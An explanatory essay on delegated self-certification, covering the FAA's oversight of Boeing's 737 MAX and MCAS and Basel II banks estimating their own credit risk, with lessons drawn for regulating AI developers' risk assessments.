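Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff check that its product meets the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every new airliner design in the United States, has done this for more than 50 years, as have aviation authorities in other countries. A manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and the FAA could not hire enough people to replace them. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a blog post that favours delegation, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

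The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and handle new or safety-critical features itself. It used to appoint individual engineers at a company as representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a programme created in 2005, the company appoints and manages these representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Most representatives also dealt with the FAA through Boeing managers, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency.

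The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and quotes several official investigations that reached similar conclusions.

Delegation has a good safety record. In May 2019 the acting head of the FAA pointed out that American airlines had operated 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve part of the credit, so the figure doesn't prove that delegation makes flying safer. Still, a system that regularly approved dangerous aircraft could hardly have produced that record. The figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

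### A new 737 that needed no simulator training

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, and that Boeing would probably design a new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, an update of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. One analyst estimated that the update would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

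Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken only about 7% or 8% of the profit. But the goal also influenced the design. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a computer-based check on the airspeed readings because of its cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

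### Software that grew stronger during development

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

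The original MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had been more careful with an earlier version on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

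Aviation had public standards that could have ruled out the MAX's version of the software. Under FAA guidance, no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, and catastrophic failures were limited to one in a billion flight-hours. If a sensor gave a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight-hours (an invented figure), software that relied on that sensor alone would misfire 10,000 times as often as the limit allows. Software that acted only when two independent sensors agreed would misfire only if both failed in the same hour, which would happen about once in 10 billion hours.

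These standards apply only to failures classed as catastrophic, and Boeing decided which failures qualified. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about it. No rule required Boeing to do so. Boeing also did not repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS stronger.

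A legal limit on the risk from AI could fail in the same way. If a developer alone decided whether its model had a dangerous ability, it could keep the limit from applying to the model without appearing to break it.

### What the FAA knew

In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They warned in their notes that emphasising it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

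On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing remove the system from the flight manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the stronger version. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it. In a January 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted that pilot.

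Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its staff had repeatedly mentioned the software by name, called it new, and told the FAA many times that it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff had also seen the stronger version in test flights. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the information had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that didn't talk to each other, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents. The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have asked for a separate technical paper, which would have exposed the danger.

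Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had originally kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated the first in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, after rejecting a draft that needed corrections. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Boeing's representatives had noticed some of the problems. One asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, and in June 2016 a representative warned about faulty readings after a test flight. Colleagues discounted this warning, and the FAA did not hear about it. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

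Commercial pressure affected the assessment at several points, including when Boeing named the software and when representatives kept warnings inside the company. AI developers' safety teams face similar pressure before a launch, and they usually have no legal duty to a regulator. The METR evaluators inside Anthropic have one advantage over Boeing's representatives, in that they do not work for the company they assess.

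Keeping more work at the FAA might not have been enough. Its engineers would still have lacked the simulator test result, and its managers sometimes overruled them in Boeing's favour, as they did over the MAX's rudder cables. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety, a problem the committee called regulatory capture.

### The two crashes

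On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had cut the power. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

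The FAA then carried out its first detailed analysis of MCAS. In a draft report in February 2019, it questioned some of the assumptions it had accepted from Boeing but found that the company had complied with the regulations. On 10 March another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

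Lion Air shares some of the blame. One of its mechanics had fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash, and investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the repair showed a different aircraft. But birds and airport equipment often damage sensors of this kind, so a safe design has to allow for a faulty one.

### Wider delegation, then a partial retreat

The House committee cites a Government Accountability Office finding from 2015, before the crashes, that companies wanted the FAA to expand the delegation programme, while unions said the agency already had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise it. In February 2017 three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They thought it went against human nature to expect a company with so much money at stake to always judge its own compliance correctly.

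Congress passed a new aviation law in October 2018, weeks before the first MAX crash. The law required the FAA to fully delegate the functions listed in a company's approved manual unless an inspection or investigation gave it a safety reason not to. It also created an office to make delegation decisions more consistent, and a panel that included manufacturers, safety experts and unions. The law came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it shows that policy was moving toward more delegation.

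Congress changed direction in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA. The FAA also approves the people who represent it inside a company, and supervisors who interfere with them can be fined. The duty to disclose is probably the most important change, since Boeing had defended not sharing the result of the simulator test by saying that no rule required it to.

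The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated powers. In 2019 it stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The MCAS fault was in the approved design, so checking each aircraft against that design would not have revealed it.

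In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years (FAA, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all aircraft of both models. The FAA continues its own inspections and audits, and Boeing still cannot approve new MAX models by itself (View from the Wing).

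Comparing alternate weeks was a better basis for the decision than the FAA had used before. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that when officials tried to return the powers in 2023, they had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The weekly comparison is still imperfect because Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and had a strong reason to be careful. A regulator could use the same method on AI companies by repeating a random sample of their safety tests and comparing the results, but it would need access to the models, as well as people who can run the tests.

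### How banks came to estimate their own risk

A bank needs capital, meaning funds from its owners that can absorb losses when borrowers don't repay. International rules agreed in Basel, Switzerland, set a minimum. The first version required €8 million of capital for every €100 million a bank lent to companies, whether the borrowers were sound or close to failure. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier loans, which paid more interest but needed no more capital.

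The second version, Basel II, let banks use their own models instead, if their supervisors approved. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year and puts it into an official formula, which gives the amount of capital it must hold. The table applies the formula for company loans, assuming that the bank loses 45% of any loan in default and that loans last two and a half years.

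| Estimated yearly chance of default | Capital needed for €100 million of loans |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

When a bank is allowed to assess its own credit risk, the regulator sets the capital formula but the bank supplies the most important input, the probability that a borrower will default. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% has to hold about a fifth less capital than it should.

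### The German study

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to test whether German banks supplied honest estimates. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between internal models and a traditional approach in which their own estimates did not affect how much capital they had to hold. The new system took effect in stages, so there were loans under both approaches at the same time. The economists compared the banks' predictions with how many borrowers later defaulted.

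The banks systematically understated their risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In a 2016 working-paper version, Behn and colleagues put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default, a gap of that size means 50% to 100% more of them default than predicted.

Loans made under internal models defaulted more often and caused larger losses than loans under the traditional approach, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans. In a 2014 version of the study, Behn and colleagues interpreted the higher rates as a sign that the banks knew about the extra risk, even though their official estimates left it out. The capital requirements of large banks, the main users of the models, fell, and these banks expanded their lending at the expense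 of smaller ones.

The financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect, but it does not seem to explain the low estimates. A related analysis of German credit data, *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, found no such error in the predicted default rates for loans under the traditional approach, although the same crisis affected those borrowers. Low predictions did not save the bank money on those loans.

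That analysis also found that banks using internal models adjusted their lending more closely to their estimates of risk. Basel II was meant to have this effect, but the estimates it relied on became less trustworthy.

The study gives some support to Koessler and colleagues' worry that numerical limits on AI risk would invite low estimates. German banks had supervisors, approved models and long records of past defaults, and their estimates were still biased. An AI developer estimating the chance of a biological attack has much less data to check its estimate against. This is a reason to have someone else make or check the estimate, not to do without one.

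### The floor on what models can save

In December 2017, the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, responded to doubts about internal models by agreeing a limit called the output floor. A bank must calculate its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, with both its own models and the standard method. The figure it uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard result. If the capital requirement is €8 million under the standard method and €4 million under the bank's models, the bank needs €5.8 million. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025.

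The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, but it does not make the estimate accurate. In the earlier example, the bank that reported 1% instead of 2% would need €7.4 million, which is above the €5.8 million floor, so the floor would not affect it. Behn and colleagues preferred simpler, more transparent rules to adding more layers on top of the models.

An AI law could use a similar floor by requiring certain safeguards for every model above a given size or ability, regardless of the developer's own risk assessment. Choosing the standard method would be difficult because AI regulators have no accepted measure comparable to the fixed risk weights used in banking.

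Understated risks would also be much harder to detect in AI. If a bank predicts 100 defaults among 10,000 loans and 200 occur, the error is obvious within a year. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 20,000 when it is 1 in 10,000, decades without a catastrophe would be consistent with either number. Regulators could instead check a developer's predictions about common events, such as how many attempts to get round a model's filters will succeed. If those predictions are regularly too optimistic, regulators could be more suspicious of its estimates of rarer ones.
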